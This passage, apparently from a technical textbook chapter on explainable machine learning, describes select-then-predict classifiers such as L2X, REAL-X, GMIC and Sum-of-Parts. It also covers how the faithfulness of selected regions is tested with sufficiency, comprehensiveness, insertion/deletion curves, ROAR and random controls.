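The methods described so far explain a classifier after it has been trained. The alternative is to build a classifier that selects k regions of its input and predicts from those regions alone. The selection is a step in the computation, so nobody has to estimate afterwards which regions the classifier used. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) calls these models "select-predict" or "explain-predict" models. In work on text, the selected words are called a *rationale*.

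### Selector, mask and predictor

A select-then-predict model has two networks with a mask between them. The *selector* receives the whole input and assigns each region a weight or a probability. A selection rule turns these numbers into a mask of ones and zeros. The *predictor* receives the masked input and outputs the class. The two networks are usually trained together, with an objective that favours correct predictions and small selections.

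The mask makes training difficult because each region is either selected or not. A slight change in a region's weight usually doesn't change the mask, so the gradient is zero and gives the network nothing to learn from. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* lists three solutions. The first samples selections at random and raises the probability of those that work well. The second also samples, but its randomness comes from added noise, so gradients can pass through a softened mask with values between 0 and 1. The third uses a softened mask without sampling.

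Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used the first solution to predict the star ratings in beer reviews from a few words of each review. For a review $x$ with rating $y$, the cost of a selection $z$ is

$$\|g(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

where $g$ is the predictor and $z_t$ is 1 if the selection includes word $t$. The first term measures the error of a prediction made from the selected words alone. The second charges for every word, like the price per region in the previous section. The third charges each time a run of selected words starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Each training step draws a few selections, computes their costs and makes the costlier ones less likely.

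The number of words selected therefore depends on $\lambda_1$ and varies between reviews. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a later version in which the user sets a target for the share of the text to select, and the penalty grows as the selected share moves away from that target.

Lei and colleagues never told the model which words to select, but 96% of the words it selected for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate came from sentences that annotators had labelled as being about that aspect. The model selected 7% to 14% of the text. Ranking words by the weights of an attention network gave 81%, 88% and 65%, respectively.

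These percentages measure plausibility, and they depend on the training data. Reviewers who like a beer's taste usually like its smell too, so words about taste can predict the smell rating. Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Without that step, words about taste could have been a sufficient rationale for the smell rating.

### L2X and a fixed k

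Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which fixes k in advance. They designed it to explain a finished classifier, but it does so by training a new selector and a new predictor. The predictor learns to reproduce the original classifier's output instead of the true label, so *Explaining by Removing* describes it as a surrogate for that classifier. L2X works as follows:

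1. The selector assigns each region $i$ a probability $p_i$.
2. A random draw adds noise $G_i$ to the logarithm of each probability and computes

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\{(\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j \exp\{(\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

At a low temperature $\tau$ (they used 0.1), one region usually gets a value close to 1 and the others get values close to 0.

3. L2X makes k independent draws and keeps each region's highest value. Two draws can land on the same region, so the mask shows at most about k regions.
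4. The predictor receives the input multiplied by this mask. Gradients of its error update both networks.
5. After training, L2X drops the noise and shows the k regions with the highest weights.

The last step is rank-and-cut, although training scored whole sets. This can go wrong in the waterbird example. Suppose k = 2, the predictor is the invented classifier, and training maximises the average class score over hard draws. The best probabilities give 71% to the bird and 29% to the lake, but every way of dividing the 71% between the head and the wing gives the same average score. If the head gets all of it, the top two regions are {H, L}, which score 0.85. If the head and wing get about 35% each, the top two are {H, W}, which score 0.60 and fail the sufficiency test.

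On real data, Chen, Song and colleagues checked the selections by running the original classifier on them. The classifier gave ten selected words the same label as the full film review for over 90% of reviews, and one selected sentence the same label for about 85%. For a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, four of 49 patches preserved the label for 95.8% of images. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of 500 reviews, about as often as people who read the full text (83.3%). Once trained, L2X produces each explanation with a single run of the selector.

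### How the choice of regions can carry the answer

If the predictor receives only the selected regions, the content of the others can't directly affect its output on any input. The predictor also trains on masked inputs, so the filler is in its training data, unlike the grey patches that distort an ordinary classifier's output.

However, the selector receives the whole input, so the masked regions can still affect the prediction through the choice of what to show.

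Suppose a model classifies an equal mix of cat and dog photos, and its selector may show its predictor only one of four patches from each photo. The animals are always in the lower half, and the upper patches contain only wall. During training, the selector learns to recognise the animal with 97% accuracy and to show the top-left patch for "cat" and the top-right patch for "dog". The predictor learns to output "cat" for the left patch and "dog" for the right. The model is therefore 97% accurate, even though the patches it gives as explanations never include any part of the animal.

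The prediction stays the same if we keep the selection fixed and replace the visible piece of wall with anything else, but it changes if we replace the hidden cat with a dog and rerun the whole model. The evidence for the prediction is therefore in the hidden part of the image, and the content of the regions shown as evidence is irrelevant.

Such a code needs very few regions. With 49 patches, there are 49 ways to show one patch and 211,876 ways to show four, and the second number is far larger than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A penalty for each region shown makes the problem worse, because a code usually needs fewer regions than real evidence does.

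L2X could explain the waterbird classifier in the same misleading way. The selector might show only the branch in every photo that the classifier scores as a waterbird, and the new predictor could learn to output 0.70 whenever it receives only a branch. The original classifier scores the branch alone at −0.15, so running it on the selection would reveal the problem. By that check, L2X's selections from film reviews and from images of 3s and 8s did contain real evidence.

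The filler used for hidden regions also affects how easily the predictor can read a code carried by the positions of the visible ones. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) treats the filler as a separate part of the model, and L2X sets it to zero. A constant filler makes the positions of the visible regions obvious to the predictor. Varied, realistic filler would make the code harder to read, but it could also restore hidden evidence, as the inpainting examples showed.

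### Evidence of encoding and a remedy

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training favours such codes. Their result assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the objective penalises each selected feature. Under these conditions, the best model selects at most one feature per input. They extend the argument to uncertain labels, where each mask can stand for a list of class probabilities.

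EVAL-X tests for encoding by training a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs, in which each feature is visible with probability one half. These masks are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from the mask. It then classifies the inputs using only the regions that the selector chose. In the cat and dog example, its accuracy would be 50%, because both classes have the same walls. An earlier test, ROAR, retrains a predictor on the selector's own masks. It would miss the problem, because the new predictor would learn to infer the label from the mask and also reach 97%.

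Jethani and colleagues applied EVAL-X to models that classify handwritten digits by selecting pixels. INVASE resembles L2X but charges for each feature instead of fixing k. REAL-X is their own method, and BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, k = 1 | 96.0% | 11.4% |
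| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit 96% of the time from a single selected pixel. Under EVAL-X, its accuracy was close to random guessing among ten digits, so the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

REAL-X applies the logic of the test to training. It trains the predictor $g$ only on random masks $r$, and the selector $q$ on the predictions that $g$ makes from its selections $s$:

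$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}\,[\log g(y \mid r \odot x)], \qquad \max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q(x)}\,[\log g(y \mid s \odot x) - \lambda |s|].$$

In the cat and dog example, a predictor trained this way gives each class a probability of 50% when it receives a piece of wall. Showing the wall doesn't improve the selector's score, so the selector has to show part of the animal.

The exact EVAL-X figures may be unreliable because the evaluator has to extrapolate when it sees only a handful of pixels. In training, each of the 784 pixels is visible with probability one half, so nearly every mask shows between 340 and 440 of them. L2X would still score badly under a better evaluator, because one pixel can't identify a digit, but the extrapolation may distort the other methods' scores. REAL-X also lost seven points when a second predictor replaced its own, possibly because its selector had adapted to quirks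 of the predictor it trained with.

On chest X-rays labelled either "normal" or "enlarged heart", in about equal numbers, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the other methods' average ranks ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This ranking also penalises encoding, because a radiologist doesn't know the code. However, it measures what a person can use rather than what the predictor uses.

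Joint training can also leave out features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. For a patient with chest pain, heart imaging may best predict survival if the troponin level is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be best if it is normal. A jointly trained selector can show the relevant image and leave out the blood test, because the predictor can infer the test result from which image is visible. In three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, and REAL-X selected it for all of them. But 3% to 11% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

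Even without a code, the selector can still determine the prediction. If a photo contains a cat and a dog, REAL-X's predictor will predict "cat" when the cat is visible and "dog" when the dog is. A reader who sees only the cat can't tell that the photo also contained evidence for "dog".

### GMIC: selected patches plus the whole image

Some models select regions but don't rely on them alone. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, describe one for mammograms, called GMIC. A mammogram is too large for a powerful network to process whole on ordinary hardware, and the signs of cancer can be tiny. GMIC therefore works in stages:

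1. A small *global* network processes the whole image, 2,944 × 1,920 pixels, and produces coarse maps of where benign and malignant findings may be.
2. A greedy rule takes the 256 × 256 patch with the highest total on these maps, sets that area of the maps to zero to limit overlap, and repeats until it has six patches.
3. A larger *local* network processes each patch at full resolution, and attention weights combine the results into one summary.
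4. A final layer combines this summary with the features from the global network and outputs the prediction.

The six patches cover at most 7% of the image. The final prediction also uses the global features, so a doctor who sees the patches can't assume that the rest of the image played no role. Shen and colleagues included the global view because the overall pattern matters in diagnosis. For example, tiny calcium deposits are common in harmless tissue but suspicious when they follow a duct.

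GMIC also computes a prediction from the patches alone, which makes it possible to measure what the global view adds. Shen and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a breast with a malignant finding scores higher than one without. The AUC was 0.892 for the global network, 0.897 for the patches and 0.913 for the combination. A hospital that wanted a prediction based only on the visible patches could use the patch output, whose AUC is 0.016 lower than the combination's.

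The position code from the cat and dog example wouldn't work in the patch output, because the local network receives cropped patches without their coordinates and the weighted sum that combines them ignores their order. The selection rule is also fixed, so errors in the patch prediction don't train it to encode information in its choices. The patch output still depends heavily on which patches are chosen. Its AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.629 when they were chosen at random.

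### Sum-of-Parts: adding up several groups

A single set of regions can be too restrictive when a prediction rests on several separate pieces of evidence. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, use several overlapping groups and add up their predictions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \, h(g_i \odot x).$$

A trained attention module creates up to 20 groups, each with the top 20% of the patches or words. Group $i$ has the mask $g_i$. An existing classifier $h$, which stays frozen, scores each group separately. A second attention module gives each group a weight $c_i$ and sets many of the weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer groups to read.

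You and colleagues prove that models which add up single features must make errors when features work in combination. If a score depends on products of features, such as a bonus that applies only when two regions are both visible, one group per product is enough to remove the error. With each letter equal to 1 when its region is visible, the waterbird score is

$$0.60H + 0.60W - 0.60HW + 0.25L - 0.15B,$$

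so five groups reproduce all sixteen scores. This decomposition is exact but awkward to read, since the group of head and wing together contributes −0.60 although both support the class. Sum-of-Parts couldn't produce it with the waterbird classifier as $h$ either. Its weights lie between 0 and 1, and that group scores +0.60 when it is visible alone. The theorem shows that suitable groups and contributions exist, not that training finds them.

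In Sum-of-Parts, the contributions add up to the prediction by construction. The whole explanation need not be small, because five groups that don't overlap would cover the entire image. The module that creates the groups receives the whole input, so encoding is again possible. Freezing the classifier helps because it then can't learn a code, but the module that sets the weights still trains together with the one that creates the groups.

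You et al. tested for leakage by training a separate network to predict the label from the masks alone. On ImageNet photographs it scored 0.10%, which is chance level. With masks from two gradient-based attribution methods, the scores were 13.4% and 10.7%. A score above chance doesn't prove that a method encodes the label in its masks, since the outline of a giraffe is real evidence of a giraffe. The chance-level result is surprising because the method's groups matched object outlines better than those of any other method tested, and outlines usually reveal something about the class. A better probe might find information that this one missed.

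### The cost in accuracy

Restricting the predictor to a selection can reduce accuracy, and the size of the loss varies widely:

| Model and task | What the predictor receives | Result | Result with the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, finding similar questions in a software forum | 12% of the words | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| The same task | 33% of the words | 55.6 | 53.0 |
| REAL-X, handwritten digits | selected pixels | 93.8% correct | 97.8% correct |
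| GMIC, malignant findings | six patches | AUC 0.897 | AUC 0.913 (patches and global view) |
| Sum-of-Parts, questions about a text | up to 20 groups of 20% | 63.4% correct | 68.2% correct |
| Sum-of-Parts, ImageNet photographs | up to 20 groups of 20% | 73.3% correct | 90.3% correct |

The forum results are mean average precision scores, which measure how high the relevant questions rank. Selecting words improved them slightly, probably because the questions are full of irrelevant detail. The REAL-X figure partly reflects Jethani and colleagues' decision to use the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's.

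The loss is largest on ImageNet photographs, at 17 percentage points. It is even larger there when an existing attribution method selects a single group. When You and colleagues kept only the 20% of patches that LIME ranked highest, the classifier was right on 67.3% of images.

When researchers varied the number of regions, adding more soon stopped improving performance. GMIC's AUC improved up to three patches and then levelled off, although its designers used six. Sum-of-Parts levelled off at five groups, and its error rate was 6 percentage points higher with two. On the beer reviews, a small share of the words gave an error close to that of the full text.

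L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from one pixel, within two points of a network that received the whole digit. When accuracy stays this high at a very small k, the selector may be encoding the class in its choice of regions rather than finding the decisive evidence. That is a reason to test for encoding before showing the regions to anyone.

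## Testing whether the regions drive the prediction

The same tests apply whether the k regions came from a ranking, a search or a trained selector. As before, $V$ is the set of all regions and $v(S)$ is the class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible.

### Sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness

Two numbers describe how a selection $S$ performs:

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = v(V) - v(S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = v(V) - v(V \setminus S).$$

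The sufficiency gap is the part of the score that disappears when only the selected regions remain, so a small gap supports a claim of sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the part that disappears when only the selected regions are missing, so a large value supports a claim of necessity. For the waterbird at k = 2:

| Selected regions | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
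|---|---|---|
| H, W | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| H, L | 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15 | 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 |

The negative gap means the head and lake alone score higher than the full photo, because masking the branch removes evidence against the class. Each pair scores better on one test, so calling either pair "more faithful" is meaningless without stating which claim is being tested. Combining the two numbers hides this disagreement, as it did in the greedy objective that rewarded both sufficiency and necessity.

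Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers. Sufficiency shows only that the selected text is enough when everything else is missing, so Salesforce's *ERASER* page overstates it by describing it as the extent to which the model actually used that text. The names also vary between papers, which makes a published score hard to interpret without its formula. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2024) calls comprehensiveness "faithfulness", while *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses "comprehensiveness" for a test that masks the least important pixels first.

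Both measures also depend on what the classifier does with an empty input. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that short or even empty rationales had high sufficiency for the class "no attack". A classifier that answers "no attack" by default gives the same answer when all the words are removed. The paper therefore rescales both measures by the drop in score that an empty input causes. Blanking the whole waterbird image lowers its score from 0.70 to 0, so the comprehensiveness of {H, W} becomes 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. The paper also found that both measures could keep shifting during training after accuracy had settled, so using them to compare classifiers is risky.

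### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion tests repeat these measurements for every k. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced them in *RISE* (2018), and the supplement by Petsiuk and colleagues sets out the deletion test as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the full image and record the class score.
2. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to zero, and record the score again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
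4. Compute the area under the curve of the score against the fraction removed.

Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. With $n$ regions and $s_i$ as the score after step $i$, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_{i-1}+s_i}{2}.$$

A good ranking gives a high insertion area and a low deletion area. To judge only the regions that a top-k explanation shows, one can stop the sum at step k and divide by k instead of n. The two waterbird orders from the previous sections give these areas:

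| Order | Insertion, all steps | Insertion, first two | Deletion, all steps | Deletion, first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (H, W, L, B) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Greedy (H, L, W, B) | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The greedy order wins on insertion and the Shapley order wins on deletion, at both lengths.

On real images, the two lengths can favor different methods. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compared its masks with occlusion, which masks one patch at a time. The new masks had better areas under the curve on both tests, but occlusion's curves were steeper at the start. Someone who plans to show only a few regions might therefore do better with occlusion.

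The shape of a heatmap also affects its score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), maps that mark a small area sharply do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary evidence as the image is filled in. HSIC-Attribution, which this paper introduced, does best on deletion, and RISE does best on insertion. The paper treats deletion as the better metric because deletion's first steps stay close to the original image.

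Some researchers mask the least important regions first. If the filler is the same, this produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, so it tests sufficiency. Masking the most important regions first tests a different claim, so the two orders can disagree without any flaw in the measurement, as they do for the waterbird's pairs. Wu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based attribution method, was the best of their ten methods when they masked the most important pixels first and the worst when they masked the least important first. They treat this as an inconsistency in the metrics, but the difference between the claims could explain it.

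Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, also report a split result. They trained two copies of a network to recognise birds, one of which had first learned to write captions. If an explanation is faithful, masking patches from most to least important should hurt the network quickly, and masking them in the reverse order should hurt it little at first. The caption-trained network did better on the first test because masking hurt it more, while the other did slightly better on the second because masking hurt it less.

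Definitions of deletion and insertion vary between papers on text, so they need checking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records how often the label flips instead of how far the probability moves. This reverses the scale, so a high deletion area and a low insertion area are good. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) defines deletion as the drop after masking the selected words, and insertion as the rise after restoring them. If no other words were masked, the two numbers are the same and the insertion test adds no evidence.

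### When the mask itself changes the score

As the freight car example showed, a score may drop only because the masked image is unlike the training data. Comprehensiveness then overstates how much the selected regions matter, because any mask would have caused that drop.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They ranked the pixels of a bird photo with two published methods and at random. Under all three rankings, masking the top 30% lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9, and masking more made little difference. The area under the confidence curve was therefore nearly the same for the random ranking as for the published methods. Across three datasets, random rankings often matched published methods on the common metrics and sometimes beat them.

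Insertion has the problem from the first step, because it starts with an image made only of filler. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours whichever method makes the image recognisable to the classifier in the fewest steps. This would explain why the choice of filler affects insertion scores less than deletion scores, although in theory it should affect both equally.

### Remedies and their flaws

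ROAR (remove and retrain) trains new networks on masked images so that the masks are familiar to them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They ranked the pixels of every image, replaced the top share with a filler, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. ROAR takes a lot of computation because they did this five times for each ranking method and each share of pixels.

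A fall in accuracy means the missing pixels held information that the rest of the image couldn't replace, but if accuracy holds, the pixels may have been either useless or redundant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is gone. For example, if ROAR masked the head in every waterbird photo, a new network could learn to rely on the wing, and the head would look unimportant.

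ROAR also tests the new networks instead of the one that needs explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. The result can't show whether five regions account for one prediction of a classifier already in use. If the shape of the mask reveals the label, the new networks can also learn to use that shape, as the previous section explained.

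ROAR also tends to give smooth heatmaps better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. For three methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Methods with smooth maps did best, and the paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) points out that processing a finished map without using the classifier or the data can't add information about the classifier, yet it often improves the ROAR score. The paper attributes this to a bias towards blurry masks. The bias probably arises because a network can recover the content of scattered holes from neighbouring pixels, but not the content of a solid patch.

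*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposes ROAD, which fills each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours. This makes the mask harder to detect, so ROAD can use the original classifier without retraining it. But Song and colleagues found the same association between blurriness and good scores in ROAD.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, propose including masked inputs in the classifier's training data, so that masked images are in distribution for the model that people will actually use. This requires control over training, and the masks used in the test must resemble those used in training.

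Training on masked images may also change how the classifier behaves. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, blanked a random 20% of the pixels in both training and test images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, while accuracy on a corrupted version of the dataset rose by 5 to 7. The networks also needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. An explanation of the retrained network therefore doesn't carry over to the original.

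Among newer proposals, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* fills hidden areas with noise computed separately for each image, to keep the result close to ordinary photos. Wu and colleagues change the test instead. Their coefficient, SaCo, divides the pixels into equal groups by rank and masks each group alone, so the damage never accumulates. If $a_i$ is the total attribution of group $i$, with group 1 ranked highest, then

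$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(a_i - a_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |a_i - a_j|}.$$

The sign is positive if masking the higher-ranked group lowers confidence at least as much as masking the lower-ranked one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. With ten groups on ImageNet photos, the ten methods scored between 0.01 and 0.46.

SaCo distinguishes real methods from random ones better than the older metrics do, but masking one region at a time is a weakness. For the waterbird, Shapley values score 0.86, losing points for ranking the head and wing above the lake, because masking either part of the bird alone changes nothing. A ranking that puts the lake first and ties the head and wing at zero would score a perfect 1. The number of groups also affects the score. The best method's fell from 0.60 with five groups to 0.37 with twenty.

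### Three controls

Since no filler is neutral, a raw score says little without something to compare it with.

The easiest control is a random selection with the same number of regions and about the same area. Over all six pairs of waterbird regions, the sufficiency gap and the comprehensiveness both average 0.15. {H, W} has a sufficiency gap of 0.10, hardly better than the average for a random pair, but its comprehensiveness of 0.60 is the highest of any pair.

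Gupta and colleagues used this control on detectors of AI-generated speech. Their explanations marked the k most important phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. For one detector, six attribution methods had average comprehensiveness between 0.34 and 0.40, but random phonemes scored 0.27. For the other detector, random phonemes scored 0.037. Five methods scored higher, from 0.052 to 0.10, but plain gradients scored only 0.015.

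A second control replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones and runs the explanation method again. If the ranking hardly changes, it can't reflect what the classifier learned. A method that always marked the main object, for example, would fail this control. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures the similarity between the two sets of attributions by their average rank correlation. For a top-k explanation, one can count the regions selected both times. Two unrelated selections of 5 regions out of 49 share about half a region on average (5 × 5/49), so an overlap of four would suggest that the selection depends little on the learned weights.

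The third control is to plant a cue at a known place. Gupta and colleagues added a short burst of noise to speech recordings and trained a network to detect it. The attribution map correctly marked the burst, but comprehensiveness was typically low because the map's uneven values didn't mask the noise completely, and the network could still detect what remained. The low scores therefore came from a flaw in the test rather than in the explanation. Masking whole regions instead of multiplying the input by a continuous map makes it less likely that part of the cue remains.

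*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut, to test whether its method picks up shortcuts. Before relying on a planted cue, it's worth moving or removing it to confirm that the classifier uses it. A method that finds a bright square or a burst of noise may still miss subtler evidence, so finding the planted cue is a minimum requirement.

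### Confident predictions from unreadable pixels

A person can learn almost nothing from an explanation even if it passes the sufficiency test and the random control. This can happen when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people, a problem Carter and colleagues call *overinterpretation*.

They used backward elimination on CIFAR-10 photos, which have 1,024 pixels each. At every step, they masked the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence least, using the average colour as filler. They kept the last 5% of the pixels, about 51 per image. The first three columns of numbers below show how often networks trained on normal photos were right. The last two are for new networks that never saw a complete photo:

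| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were on average 0.012 to 0.035 more confident in the selected pixels than in the full images, so their sufficiency gap was negative, like that of the head and lake. Four people classified 100 of these images from the same 5% of pixels and were right 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on the full images.

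The results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and the selected pixels tended to lie near the borders. In an image of a pizza they followed the plate and the table, and in an image of a traffic light they were in the sky. Networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the original network on full images.

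Carter and colleagues favour the reading that these pixels hold a real signal in the dataset, because new networks trained on them generalised to test images. On this view, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense, and a method that produces sensible pictures obscures the classifier's reliance on these pixels.

The other reading is that the search created the result. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, and the search looks for a combination that one network responds to strongly when the rest of the image is blank. The transfer test supports this reading. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those same pixels. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. These figures are above the 10% for random pixels, so the selections contain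 some evidence that other networks can use, but most of their effect is specific to one network. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns can solve the same task.

The retraining results are weaker evidence for a dataset signal than they look. The original network processed the whole image before the search chose the pixels, so the choice of pixels can encode the network's prediction, just as a selector can encode a label. Carter and colleagues searched for pixels that supported the predicted class, not the true one. This keeps the true labels out of the search, but the predictions are right more than 90% of the time, so the chosen pixels can still encode the true label indirectly for most images.

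Their results for mixed pairs of networks suggest that such leakage happened. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected with a ResNet18 reached 94.9%, although a ResNet20 trained on full photos reaches only 92.5%. In the other direction, a ResNet18 trained on pixels selected with a ResNet20 reached 92.5%, well below its usual 95.2%. In both cases, accuracy was closer to the usual accuracy of the network used for selection than to that of the network being trained. Testing a network trained on random 5% subsets on the selected pixels would help, because that network can't have learned to use the choice of pixels as a clue.

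Random pixels alone are enough for about 50% accuracy, so even sparse pixels hold real information, probably about colour. With that filler, the selected pixels are also sufficient for the network used to select them. But this doesn't prove that the network relies on them when the rest of the photo is visible. Larger regions reduce the problem, because there are only 1.9 million ways to choose five of 49 patches and each patch is big enough to recognise. They don't remove it, since a patch of sky can still be enough for the network to predict "traffic light".

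### Do errors rest on smaller sets?

Carter and colleagues found that sufficient sets were smaller when the network was wrong. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite, with larger sets for errors in all 15 of their classifiers. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The set is large enough when | confidence reaches a fixed threshold | the original class ranks first |
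| Images included | only those classified at or above the threshold | all sampled images with known labels |
| Search | backward, one pixel at a time | forward, in order of responsibility |
| Data for the main result | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Filler | zero after normalisation | zero after preprocessing |

The fillers are practically the same, so they are unlikely to be the cause. The differences in the first two rows matter more. Carter and colleagues use a threshold of 99%, so they study only the unusual errors that the network made with great confidence. Kelly and colleagues include all errors, and in many of those a rival class probably scored nearly as high as the predicted one. The classifier may then need more pixels to rank the original class first. Their statistical model adjusts for differences in accuracy between classifiers but not for confidence in each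 image.

Low confidence can't explain why Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images at every threshold. Those images had lower confidence on average, which should have made the sets larger. Both findings could therefore be correct, one for confident errors on small images and the other for errors in general on ImageNet. Running one search on the same images with both stopping rules would show how much the rule matters. Until someone does that, the size of a sufficient set isn't a reliable warning that a prediction is wrong.

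### When a method optimises the test

A method that optimises the insertion area will score well on insertion. Greedy selection on the class score nearly does this, so its lead over the Shapley order for the waterbird (0.66 against 0.60) is expected. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly, then uses the difference between them as its measure of faithfulness. It also tests other properties, such as the effect of randomised weights, and checks how the scores change with the masking method.

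*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that simple methods can greatly improve scores on the measures for text explanations, sometimes to nearly perfect, without producing selections that anyone would call more faithful. The paper doesn't treat this as cheating. A benchmark is meant to encourage people to improve their scores, so it fails if better scores don't bring better explanations.

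*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion curve for images and then examined the network's internal computation. It reports that even completely black inputs can produce high confidence. A high insertion score shows that the visible pixels produce the output, but the network may compute that output differently than it did for the original image.

Regions can legitimately be optimised for a test if the explanation is used only to report that test's result. For example, a search can look for two regions that keep the score above 0.63 with a grey filler, and the caption can report that result. But the same number isn't independent evidence that the method is faithful in general. Testing the regions with a different filler, or with the measure that the search didn't optimise, gives a fairer comparison.

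### A minimum test protocol

For a single explanation, the following steps take 207 runs of the classifier:

1. State the claim (sufficiency, necessity or both), the filler and the threshold before running any test.
2. Record the class score for the full input, the blank input, the selected regions alone and the input without them. Compute the sufficiency gap and the comprehensiveness.
3. Repeat the last three measurements with a second filler of a different kind, such as inpainting after a fixed colour.
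4. Draw 100 random selections with the same k and a similar area, and compute both measures for each with the first filler. Report how many do at least as well as the explanation.
5. Say which of these measures, if any, the selection method optimised.

The method itself also needs two checks, one with randomised weights and one with a planted cue. These are necessary for each type of classifier but not for every image.

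In the waterbird example, the second filler can change the result. If it inpaints a lake that the classifier still treats as water, {H, W} and {H, L} both have a sufficiency gap of −0.15, and the comprehensiveness of {H, L} falls from 0.25 to 0. The report on this explanation should include both results and note that the inpainted region still contained water.

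## Repeating the explanation: noise, ties and rival answers

The tests in the previous section evaluate one set of regions, but running the explanation method again may produce a different set for the same prediction. Random noise in the attribution scores, a small change to the photo or retraining the classifier can cause this. Sometimes both sets are correct. The cause matters because taking more samples reduces noise but doesn't rule out either set when both are correct.

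### Noise at the cut

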